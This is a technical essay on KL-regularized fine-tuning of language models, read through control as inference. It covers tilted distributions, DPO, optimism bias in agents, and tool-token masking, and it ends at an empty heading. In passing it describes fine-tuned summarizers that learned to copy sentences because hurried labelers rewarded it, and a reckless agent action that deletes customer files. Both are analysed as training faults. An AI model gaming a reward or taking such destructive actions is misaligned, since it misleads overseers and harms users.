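# What Control as Inference Predicts about Failures of KL-Regularized Language Model Fine-Tuning

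## Control as inference and the objective for fine-tuning language models

Control as inference solves decision problems using probability. The planner assumes that the outcome was good and infers what the agent probably did, instead of searching for the best action. The approach developed in control theory and robotics, where engineers hoped to use statistical algorithms on planning problems too large to solve directly.

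Developers of language models arrived at the same mathematics while working on a different problem. A model trained only on internet text imitates that text, including the parts nobody wants imitated. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by scoring its answers and shifting it toward answers that score well. The score is called the reward, and when it is derived from people's judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model pushed too hard toward reward can end up writing nonsense, so developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations as of 2026 include this penalty.

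Maximizing reward minus a KL penalty for drift from the original model is a kind of inference problem that control theorists had already studied. They had learned a fair amount about how inference-based control fails. For instance, it can produce policies that are too optimistic about their environment or too risk-seeking. Each of these faults has to be checked separately in language models, because two systems can share an equation and still differ in ways the equation doesn't capture.

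### States, rewards and a measure of drift

In reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, written τ, is one complete run of states and actions. Its probability is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

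A language model fits this scheme imperfectly but well enough. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the trajectory is the finished answer. The reward usually comes once, at the end. For most purposes, one can treat the whole answer y to a prompt x as a single action with probability π(y|x).

The penalty for drift uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two distributions P and Q:

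KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The divergence is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.51 with the fair coin first and 0.37 with the biased coin first. In fine-tuning, the new model comes first and the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning, comes second. The average is therefore taken over text that the new model writes, and the penalty is steep where the new model favors text that the reference model gave little probability. The penalty is infinite if the new model gives any probability to text that has zero probability under the reference model, so it rules out such text.

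Summing over all possible texts is impractical, so the usual shortcut, as Lambert describes it, is to sample an answer from the model in training, add up the log-probabilities that each of the two models gives to the answer's tokens, and take the difference.

### The graphical model

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) starts from a graphical model, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows showing which quantities depend on which. The nodes are states and actions, and arrows run from each state and action to the next state. So far, the diagram represents what can happen but not which outcomes are good.

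Levine therefore attaches one more node to every time step, the optimality variable O. It takes the value 1 (yes, this step was optimal) or 0, and its probability depends on the reward:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/β)

Here β is a positive number called the temperature. O doesn't correspond to anything in the world; we introduce it to have something to condition on. At β = 1, the probability of "yes" is 1 for a reward of 0, 0.37 for a reward of −1, and 0.05 for a reward of −3. Positive rewards would give probabilities above one, but if the rewards have an upper bound, we can subtract it from all of them without changing the problem.

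Next comes Bayes' rule. Suppose that O = 1 at every step. The probability of a trajectory given that supposition is

p(τ | all O = 1) ∝ p(τ) · exp(total reward of τ / β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". The factor p(τ) is the prior, the probability of the trajectory when the agent acts by default. Levine lets the default be uniform over actions, remarking that this costs no generality because any other default can move into the reward as an extra term. For language models the default is anything but uniform. It is the reference model, with everything that model learned from its data.

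To act, an agent needs a policy and not just a ranking of whole trajectories. One gets it by working backwards from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the log-probability that every step from now on is optimal, given the current state and action, and let V(s) be the same quantity given the state alone. With π₀ for the default policy,

V(s) = log Σ π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a))

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

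These are "soft" versions of the value functions in ordinary reinforcement learning, where V is the maximum of Q over actions. If two actions are equally likely by default and have Q-values of −1 and −2, the policy takes the better one with probability 0.73. Multiplying the Q-values by ten, to −10 and −20, raises that probability to 0.99995, so the policy is practically a hard maximum. Lowering β has the same effect as scaling up the Q-values.

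None of this required a stochastic environment. When the next state depends partly on chance, there are two ways to proceed, and they give different answers.

Exact conditioning applies Bayes' rule to every variable in the diagram, so the evidence that "all went well" changes the probabilities of both the actions and the environment's responses. Someone who hears that a picnic was a success should think it more likely both that the host chose a good spot and that it stayed dry. In Levine's equations, the posterior contains p(next state | state, action, all O = 1), which may differ from the true transition probability, and the backup from future to present values becomes optimistic.

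Policy-only inference forbids the second kind of revision. Levine approximates the posterior by a distribution in which the starting state and the environment keep their true probabilities and only the policy may change, then looks for the closest such distribution in the KL sense. This is a form of variational inference, the general method of replacing an awkward posterior with the nearest member of a manageable family. The environment's terms cancel, and what remains to maximize, after multiplying through by β, is

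E[total reward] − β · E[Σ log (π(a|s) / π₀(a|s))]

The second expectation is the KL divergence of the agent's trajectories from the default ones. Dividing the whole expression by β gives a lower bound on the log-probability that all goes well under default behavior, so statisticians call it an evidence lower bound.

### How the KL penalty reached language models

Levine traces the connection between control and inference to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1960 described how an algorithm for estimating hidden states could also solve a class of control problems. KL divergence was introduced as a cost later, for mathematical convenience. In Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009), a system has passive dynamics, which describe how it behaves without control, and the agent chooses new transition probabilities directly. The agent incurs a cost for each state it visits, plus the KL divergence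 of its chosen probabilities from the passive ones. The KL term gives the optimum a closed form and makes the Bellman equation, the recursion that planners solve for future costs, linear.

In Todorov's smallest example, a coin toss costs 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can bias the coin, but doing so adds a KL cost. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27, for a total cost of about 0.38. Leaving the coin fair would cost 0.5, and forcing tails every time would cost 0.69, all of it from the KL term. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, the same method recovered shortest path lengths about five times faster than dynamic programming. There, Todorov set the state costs high enough to far outweigh the KL term, which served only to make the problem solvable.

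Physicists had meanwhile developed a related continuous-time formulation. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces it to treatments of quantum mechanics as a random process. In the version Kappen worked out in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, noise in the system plays the role of temperature, and the optimal behavior changes qualitatively beyond a critical noise level. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, then covered both lines of work with one formula. They wrote the cost of a policy as a single KL divergence over entire trajectories and showed that the optimal distribution over trajectories is the uncontrolled distribution multiplied by the exponentiated negative cost and rescaled. They pointed out that a control problem of this class is therefore an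 inference problem, so any approximate inference algorithm can be applied to it.

Levine's review also covers work by Marc Toussaint and Brian Ziebart. Toussaint adapted an approximate message-passing algorithm to planning. Ziebart worked on the inverse problem, inferring the reward a person is pursuing from the person's actions. Ziebart's "maximum causal entropy" method is equivalent to the policy-only inference that Levine derives.

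In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) extended control as inference to generated sequences. They had a neural network that composed melodies passably note by note but wandered over longer stretches. They wanted to improve it with a reward based on rules of music theory, without letting those rules overwrite what the network had learned from real music. So they froze a copy of the trained network as the prior policy and maximized reward minus KL divergence from it. For comparison, they also tried adding only the frozen network's log-probability to the reward. The optimum of that simpler scheme is a deterministic policy, whereas the optimum of the KL version is stochastic, because a KL divergence also contains the new policy's own log-probability. They also noted that the environment's transition probabilities drop out of the equations, because the next state is just the old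 one with a token appended.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the KL penalty to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and replaced hand-written rules with a reward learned from human choices. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the output, it holds the model within the range of text where the learned reward is valid, and in their style tasks it helped define the task, since the labelers judged only style and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent. With 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues needed the KL term because they could not fully trust their reward, whereas Todorov had needed it for tractability.

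### The tilted distribution

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Let π₀ be the reference model and π any candidate for the fine-tuned one. The KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

with the expectation over answers y that π writes. A small β means a weak penalty and strong optimization. Collecting both terms into one sum gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

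This has the form of a KL divergence except that the quantities π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the tilted distribution, the reference model tilted toward reward. Put it back into the objective and the result is

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π⋆)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π⋆, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum.

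*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) builds its argument on this identity. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty is the same as minimizing a KL divergence to a fixed target, π⋆. This divergence measures how far the model still has to go to reach π⋆, whereas the penalty measures how far it has moved from the reference model, π₀. In the language of control as inference, π₀ is the prior, exp(r/β) is the probability of the optimality variable, π⋆ is the posterior, and fine-tuning is variational inference.

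The optimality variable has a literal meaning for some rewards, though not for a reward fitted to human preferences. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the tilted distribution is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. At β = 0.5, the formula squares that probability, as though each text had to pass two independent checks.

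Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the reference model and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Each answer's weight is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), and its target probability is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Weight, β = 1 | Target, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Target, β = 0.5 |
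|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 2.22 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 5.46 | 0.66 |

At β = 1 the best answer is still not the most probable one, because its probability under the reference model was so low. Halving β to 0.5 makes it the most probable by a wide margin. Expected reward rises from 0.5 under the reference model to 1.06 at β = 1 and 1.59 at β = 0.5, while the KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0 to 0.30 and then 1.06.

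At β = 1, the tilted distribution scores J = 0.77, while the reference model scores 0.5. Always giving answer C gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a KL penalty of 2.30, for a score of −0.30, so a model that always gives the best answer scores lower than one that was never fine-tuned. The objective rewards a spread of answers, though researchers disagree on whether a spread is worth having for its own sake. The optimal score of 0.77 is β log Z, an exponential average of the rewards under the reference model. It exceeds the ordinary average of 0.5 because exponentials give the high rewards extra weight.

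Korbak and colleagues conclude from the identity that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They observe that maximizing reward without a KL term makes the text degenerate, while some methods outside reinforcement learning that minimize a divergence work well, and they infer that the divergence accounts for the success. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, puts this more formally by describing RLHF as a special case of distribution matching. The observation is fair, but the identity does not favor either view, because J has the same optimum whether it is treated as a reward with a KL penalty or as a divergence to minimize.

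The Bayesian account also left one finding unexplained, as Korbak and colleagues admitted. Other researchers had found that reward during RLHF training rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. A partial explanation is possible if rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the mean reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. But this relation describes the optima for different values of β, and a training run at a single β need not pass through them, so the match may be partly coincidence.

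### From preferences to a reward

People are bad at giving consistent scores and better at saying which of two answers they prefer. Ziegler and colleagues found as much in early experiments, so they showed labelers four answers at a time and asked for the best. They then trained a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and an answer to one number, on the assumption that a labeler picks an answer with probability proportional to exp(reward). With only two answers on offer, this is the Bradley–Terry model:

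P(labeler prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices labelers made as probable as possible. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C would mean that labelers prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time.

Only differences in reward appear in the formula, so adding 100 to every answer's reward would not change its predictions. The tilted distribution would not change either, because the extra factor cancels in Z. Scale does matter, because doubling all rewards has the same effect on the target as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's own answers, to make β comparable across runs. Even so, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments, the researchers instead adjusted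 β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. The trick is to solve the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward:

r(y) = β · log (π⋆(y) / π₀(y)) + β · log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry looks only at differences, so it cancels. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the log-ratios of target to reference are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2 shifted down by log Z. A language model together with its reference model thus contains an implicit reward. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with the loss

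−log σ( β · log [π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β · log [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] )

where labelers preferred y₁ to y₂ and σ is the function 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Given plentiful comparisons and a flexible enough model, the minimum is the tilted distribution for the reward that best fits the preferences, the same place to which RLHF is headed. Actual training can stray from it. The loss constrains only the gap between the two answers, and a model can widen the gap while the preferred answer itself grows less probable. Lambert describes a common patch, an extra term that keeps the probability of the preferred answer high in absolute terms.

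### Where a fault can enter

When a fine-tuned model misbehaves, the fault may lie in the target, in the model's approximation of it, or in the reward used to define the target. Korbak and colleagues separate the first two, which they call modelling and inference, and treat the reward model's errors as a further problem outside their main argument.

A fault in the target would remain even with a flawless reward and unlimited computing power. The tilted distribution depends on β, the reference model, and the decision to exponentiate the reward, and any of these could be a poor choice. Exponentiating is standard, but for a hard rule, such as never cursing, Korbak and colleagues mention the alternative of giving every text that breaks the rule a probability of zero and leaving the relative odds of all other texts unchanged.

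The approximation can fail even when the target is good. Kappen and colleagues tried two approximate algorithms on the same inference problems in a toy world of stacked blocks. Belief propagation failed to converge once there were more than a few positions for the blocks, while the other algorithm was slower but found a correct plan every time. For language models, Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall in a task where they knew the reward function. They estimated the tilted distribution's expected reward by reweighting a large number of texts sampled from the reference model, then compared their trained models against it. After two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, a significant gap remained, and longer training closed most of it. They could check this only at modest KL divergences, because reweighting at larger ones would have required too many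 samples.

Finally, training can optimize the reward as intended and still go wrong because the reward is a poor measure of quality. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on one dataset and 84% on the other. The researchers explain that labelers in a hurry had probably relied on checking for copied sentences, which is a fast way to judge accuracy.

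It is important to distinguish these faults because fixing one can make another worse. Suppose that, in the three-answer example, the reward model scores C at 2 when its true quality is −1, but is right about A and B. The average true quality is 0.2 for the reference model, 0.04 for the exact optimum at β = 1, and −0.39 for the exact optimum at β = 0.5. An optimizer that stopped somewhere between the reference model and the target would do less damage than one that reached the target, and the extra training that closed the gap for Ziegler and colleagues would make this model worse.

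## Optimism about how the environment will respond

When outcomes depend partly on chance, exact conditioning leads a planner to expect better luck than it will get, and to choose actions that succeed only with that luck. A better optimizer doesn't help, because the target itself is wrong. The remedy is to let inference change only the agent's choices. Most fine-tuning of language models already does this, though some shortcuts reintroduce the problem.

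### The optimistic backup

A planner that works backwards from the last step has to value each action before it knows which state will follow. The obvious method is to average the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Exact conditioning gives something else. At β = 1, the backup in Levine's tutorial is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(next state))]

where the expectation uses the environment's true probabilities. This follows directly from the definitions. Q is the log-probability that everything goes well from here on, and the probability of that is an average, over next states, of the probability that things go well from each of them. Taking the logarithm of that average puts the log outside the expectation and the exponential inside.

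The result is never lower than the ordinary average, and equals it only when every possible next state has the same value. Levine points out that one excellent outcome can dominate the backup even when likelier outcomes are terrible.

The same conditioning also revises the environment:

p(next | s, a, all O = 1) = p(next | s, a) · exp(V(next)) / E[exp(V(next))]

This is the formula for the tilted distribution with the environment in place of the reference model. It correctly describes what probably happened, given that all went well. But a planner needs to know what will happen if it acts, and it can't use success as evidence because it doesn't yet know whether it will succeed.

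Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble that gives a reward of +3 with probability 0.2 and −3 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is −1.8. By default the agent picks each action with probability 0.5, and β = 1.

| | Exact conditioning | Policy-only inference |
|---|---|---|
| Value given to the gamble | 1.40 | −1.80 |
| Probability of choosing it | 0.80 | 0.14 |
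| Assumed chance that it pays off | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Reward the agent expects | 2.36 | −0.26 |
| Reward it gets on average | −1.44 | −0.26 |

An agent that tossed a coin between the two actions would lose 0.90 on average, which is less than exact conditioning loses. The gap between the methods depends on β. At β = 10, both choose the gamble about 46% of the time. At β = 0.5, exact conditioning chooses it 99% of the time and policy-only inference chooses it 3% of the time.

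On Levine's reading of the error, exact conditioning behaves as though the agent could control the environment as well as its own actions, subject to a penalty that grows with the distance from the environment's true behavior. In the example, raising the chance of a win from 0.2 to 0.99 incurs a KL penalty of 1.54 and raises the expected payoff of the gamble to 2.94, which leaves the 1.40 in the table. An agent with that power would sensibly use it to remove the bad outcomes of risky actions, but no real agent has it. The same exponential average appears in risk-sensitive control. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) explains that the sign of one parameter there determines whether the controller seeks or avoids risk. Control as inference corresponds to the risk-seeking sign.

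### Holding the environment fixed

Levine's correction is policy-only inference, which keeps the environment's true probabilities. To see what that does to the backup, start at the last step, where Q is just the reward and the soft value V follows from it as before. One step earlier, an action contributes its own reward plus the value of whatever state comes next. Nothing in the optimization can alter how often each next state comes up, so its value enters as a plain average:

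Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(next state)]

The same step is repeated backward to the start. The log of an average exponential remains in V, where the average is over the agent's own actions. This is harmless because the agent controls those actions. The term no longer appears in Q, where the average was over chance outcomes.

Levine admits that the fix is a little unsatisfying, since it departs from simply writing down a graphical model and computing the posterior. The modeler has to know in advance which variables the agent controls and build that into the inference procedure. Bayes' rule can't supply this information, because it treats good decisions and good luck as equally good explanations for success.

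If only one next state is possible, log E[exp(V)] equals E[V] and the two methods give the same result. The fault can therefore occur only when the environment's response is uncertain.

### Single answers

When a language model writes a token, the next state is the old text with that token added. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) gives this transition a probability of 1, and *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for models that take an image along with the prompt. Exact conditioning cannot change a transition that is already certain. For a single answer to a given prompt, it therefore leads to the same tilted distribution as KL-regularized fine-tuning, without optimism about the environment.

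The model chooses its tokens at random, but that randomness belongs to the policy, which inference is supposed to change. The prompt comes from outside the policy. In Levine's equations, exact conditioning also revises the distribution over starting states, so a joint posterior over prompts and answers would favor easy prompts. This can't distort the answer to any one prompt, though, and training doesn't change the dataset from which developers draw prompts.

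The ordinary chat version of RLHF is therefore safe from this particular fault. (Uncertainty about the reward itself can let an exponential average back in, by a different route.)

### Tools, web pages and users

Agents differ because part of their next state comes from outside the model. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024), the next state in an interactive task consists of the old text, the model's action and an observation. The observation might be the output of a program, a web page or a reply from a user.

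Some of the environment's responses involve no chance. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve math problems with the help of a code interpreter, and note that the model's code determines what the interpreter returns. Other responses are less predictable. What a model writes does not determine a person's reply, a web page may change between visits, and a command may fail because a server is down.

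An observation can also be fixed but uncertain to the model. A search engine with a frozen index always returns the same passages for the same query, so the engine adds no randomness to training. But a model that plans by guessing what the engine will return spreads its predictions over many possibilities. Exact conditioning on those guesses would be optimistic even though the engine is deterministic.

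Xiong and colleagues write down the KL-regularized objective for this setting. A run consists of the model's actions a₁, a₂ and so on, with an observation after each one except the last. Its probability under the fine-tuned model is a product of policy terms π(a|s) and environment terms P(o|s, a). Its probability under the reference model has the same environment terms, because both models face the same world. In the ratio of the two they cancel:

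log [probability under π / probability under π₀] = Σ log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

So a KL penalty over whole runs is just a penalty on the tokens that the model wrote. If the observations in training come from the real environment, the expected reward uses the true probabilities as well. Together these two facts give policy-only inference. Solving the objective backwards, Xiong and colleagues get

Q(s, a) = E[V(next state)]

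V(s) = β · log Σ π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

with the reward arriving at the last step. This is Levine's corrected backup, with the reference model as the default policy.

Actual agent training comes close to this form. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to query a search engine partway through an answer and continue with the retrieved passages in view. The passages came from a real retriever running over a copy of Wikipedia. The researchers penalized KL divergence from a reference model and, to stabilize training, left retrieved tokens out of both the training loss and the penalty. Their argument doesn't mention the optimism problem, but their method still includes the remedy, because what the retriever returns does not depend on whether the run later succeeds.

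### How the optimism can return

A language model can predict a tool's output just as it predicts its own next word, so it contains an implicit model of the environment, which training can bias.

Suppose that a sales agent makes an aggressive offer to 1,000 customers, of whom 200 accept. A developer keeps the successful conversations and trains on every token in them, including the customers' replies. In that data, every customer who hears the aggressive offer accepts it. The fine-tuned model will learn to predict acceptance with near certainty where the true figure is 20%. What it has learned is P(reply | offer, success), the posterior that exact conditioning would compute. (The agent's own words in those conversations carry a related bias, which would remain if the developer removed the replies.)

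Reinforcement learning can do something similar without discarding any runs. It weights each token by the advantage, which is how much better or worse the run did than expected, so tokens in better runs become more likely and tokens in worse runs become less likely. This update improves the policy when applied to the model's own tokens, but when applied to a customer's reply, it raises the probability the model assigns to welcome replies.

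*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh et al., 2026) uses this update on purpose. Its agents learn to play games inside a learned simulation of the game, and an added loss pushes the simulation's transitions toward high reward. The paper describes this loss as structurally the same as the policy loss, with the probability of the next state in place of the probability of the action. On a suite of Atari games, the change raised the average score from 97% to 153% of the human level. The agents also kept playing the real game, where optimism led them to try things and the new data kept correcting the simulation. An agent that acts on an optimistic prediction once, with no chance to correct it, doesn't get that benefit.

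A biased prediction does little harm while the real environment supplies the outcomes, but it becomes a problem when an agent or developer relies on the prediction instead. For example, an agent might imagine how a user would respond to several possible messages and send the one with the best imagined reply, or a developer might train the agent against a simulated user. One practical reason to simulate is cost. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trained search agents with a language model in place of the search engine, reports that about 64,000 queries cost $587 with Google and $35 with a 7-billion-parameter simulator.

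A simulator trained only on successes would do more damage than exact conditioning. In the gamble example, it would show the gamble paying off every time. The agent would value the gamble at 3 and choose it 95% of the time, compared with 80% under exact conditioning, which penalizes the agent for assuming improbable luck. *Mismatched No More* (2021) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning with a learned model of the environment. If the model and the policy are trained together on the paper's objective, the best model weights each trajectory's true probability by its return. Planning in that model with the original reward overestimates the return, but a suitably adjusted reward keeps the estimate a valid lower bound.

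Researchers have seen the problem in neighboring fields. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang et al., 2022) studies transformers, the type of network behind language models, that predict states and actions together as one sequence. Such a network has trouble separating the effects of the policy from how the environment happened to respond. The researchers warn that this makes it optimistic in uncertain settings, which could be dangerous in a self-driving car. They propose learning the policy and the world model separately, then searching for policies that hold up across several possible futures. This approach performed better in simulated driving tasks.

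*MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that predict the results of a robot's actions, includes a case that looks a lot like the sales example. A robot arm reached for a milk carton but failed to lift it. Given the same action, the video model Wan2.2 predicted a clean grasp and a successful lift. *MiraBench* attributes the error to training data that mostly showed robots succeeding. This explanation is plausible, but a single episode can't establish it.

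### Direct preference optimization with chance outcomes

Xiong and colleagues found another place where luck can enter, in the multi-turn version of DPO. Ordinary DPO relies on an exact relation between a reward and the log-ratio of two models. With observations in the middle of a run, that relation gains an extra term:

reward of run = β · Σ log [π⋆(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] + V(first state) + Σ [V(next state) − E[V(next state)]]

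DPO can compute the first sum. V(first state) cancels between two runs with the same prompt. The last sum measures luck, or how much better the observations turned out than expected. It is zero for a code interpreter, so the method was valid for the math problems that Xiong and colleagues studied. It isn't zero for human replies, and they warn that the loss is then biased and doesn't lead to the optimal policy.

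The gamble shows how large the bias can be. Suppose labelers compare finished runs according to the Bradley–Terry model, and each comparison pairs a run that took the gamble with one that took the safe action. Labelers prefer a winning gamble 95% of the time and a losing one 5% of the time, so they prefer the gamble in about 23% of all comparisons. At β = 1, a model fitted to these choices takes the gamble 23% of the time, when it should take it 14% of the time.

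That error is a pull toward indifference between the actions, though it looks like optimism here. If the gamble won 80% of the time, the fitted model would take it 77% of the time instead of the correct 86%. The function that turns reward differences into preferences flattens out at both ends, so averaging over luck shrinks the apparent difference between actions in either direction. Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the luck term with a separate value network and correcting for it in the loss, but they leave this to future work.

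### What the masking experiments measured

The simplest protection against biased predictions of the environment is to leave its tokens out of the loss. Practitioners mostly do this already, and call it masking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls the practice non-negotiable and gives tool results and retrieved passages a weight of zero, because otherwise "you reinforce text the model never chose". *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, masks the query results so that the model doesn't memorize the contents of the database. The model still sees the masked text, so it can use a result without being trained to predict it.

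Several groups have tried removing the mask. Jin and colleagues tested their search agents on seven question-answering datasets. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the exact answer to an average of 43.1% of questions with the mask and 34.3% without it. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30.3% and 26.2%. *ZeroSearch* found a smaller drop in its average score, from 36.1 to 34.5. In *Tool-Star* (2025), which gives a model several tools, the reward quickly collapsed to −1 without the mask. *Tool-Star* notes that this contrasts with earlier findings for single tools and suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

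These results support masking, but they provide little evidence about optimism, because they all measure task scores or rewards, which can fall for many reasons. For example, retrieved passages are long, and a loss on thousands of tokens that the model didn't choose adds a lot of noise to the training signal. None of the experiments measured whether the model trained without masking came to expect better search results than it got. The claim that reward-weighted training on environment tokens makes a language model optimistic therefore rests on the derivation and on evidence from other kinds of models. Researchers could easily test the claim directly by asking the model before each tool call how likely the call is to succeed, then comparing its answers with how often such calls do succeed.

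Training on environment tokens can sometimes help. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate 50,000 recorded sessions at a computer terminal, with or without a loss on the terminal's output, and then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. The versions performed about equally well after imitation but differed after reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, the smaller model then solved 7.2% of tasks in a single attempt if it had been trained to predict the output and 5.6% if it hadn't. The larger model did slightly worse with this training in a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks when it had 16 attempts at each (27.0% against 23.6%).

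The difference may come from how the training loss weights tokens. Zhang and colleagues' imitation stage weights every output token equally, whatever the outcome of the session. *ECHO* (2026) does the same during reinforcement learning, applying an ordinary prediction loss to terminal output from the model's own runs and the advantage only to action tokens. If the data include failures at their natural rate, a model trained this way learns how often commands fail. It would become optimistic only if the failures had been removed from the data beforehand. Zhang and colleagues did not test for optimism, and terminal output is less random than a customer's reply.

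They did find that training on actions alone made a model worse at predicting terminal output than it had been before fine-tuning. So masking environment tokens out of the loss doesn't preserve a model's ability to predict its environment. It isn't known whether the errors this introduces are biased toward favorable outcomes.

### Rewards of 0 or 1

Much agent training uses a verifiable reward, which is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Jin and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for an exact match with the known answer. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on five benchmarks, with tasks including household tasks, shopping and app use. Each benchmark defines success as a yes-or-no outcome.

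Here the exponential average loses most of its power to mislead. If an action succeeds with probability p, its exponential average is

β · log(1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1))

This depends only on p and rises with it. The ordinary average is p itself, so both rank the actions in the same order. Exact conditioning overvalued the gamble because the gamble combined a high prize with a low chance of winning. When every success is worth 1, no action can offer a higher prize. Exact conditioning still overestimates the chance of success, but it can't rank an action higher merely for being riskier.

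The exemption covers only the order of the actions, not how often the agent picks each one. Take two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, equally likely by default, at β = 0.1. Under policy-only inference, the agent picks the better one 98% of the time. Under exact conditioning it does so only 64% of the time, because the weights are roughly proportional to the success probabilities. Exact conditioning thus favors the better action too weakly here, although it favored the gamble too strongly.

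The exemption also weakens when the agent has more decisions to make. In exact conditioning, p is the chance of success if the reference model makes the remaining decisions, so it combines luck with choices the agent could still improve. Suppose a coding agent can either write its own patch or depend on an outside service. Half of the patches the reference model might write would pass the tests. The service works 55% of the time, and nothing the agent writes afterward changes the result. Exact conditioning ranks the service higher, at 0.55 against 0.50. Policy-only inference at β = 0.1 values the patch at 0.93 and the service at 0.55, because the agent can learn to write patches that pass but can't learn to make the service work.

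Getting this right in practice requires good estimates of the average outcome, which are hard to obtain. Liu and colleagues found that the value estimates in a standard training method ranked alternative actions less accurately the further a decision was from the end of the task, until the ranking was close to random. This approximation error can affect a training run even when its target is correct.

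The exemption no longer holds when there is a third possible outcome. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, 0 for harmless failure and −10 for serious damage, such as deleting a customer's files. A cautious action succeeds half the time and otherwise fails harmlessly. A reckless action succeeds 70% of the time and does serious damage the other 30%, for an average reward of −2.3. At β = 1, exact conditioning slightly prefers the reckless action, because exp(−10) is so close to zero that the damage barely counts. Policy-only inference picks the reckless action 6% of the time.

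## Training on successful attempts when luck played a part

Leaving the customers' replies out of the training loss would stop the sales agent from learning that everyone accepts the aggressive offer. But the agent would still imitate only the conversations in which the offer worked, and those succeeded partly by luck.

The harm from training on lucky successes depends on what counts as a success. If success is a yes-or-no outcome and the developer only wants it to happen more often, imitating the successes exactly can't make the agent worse, though it may barely improve it. If the developer keeps only the attempts with the largest payoffs, the agent can learn to favor risky actions that occasionally have a large payoff, even when their average payoff is lower.

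### Imitating what worked

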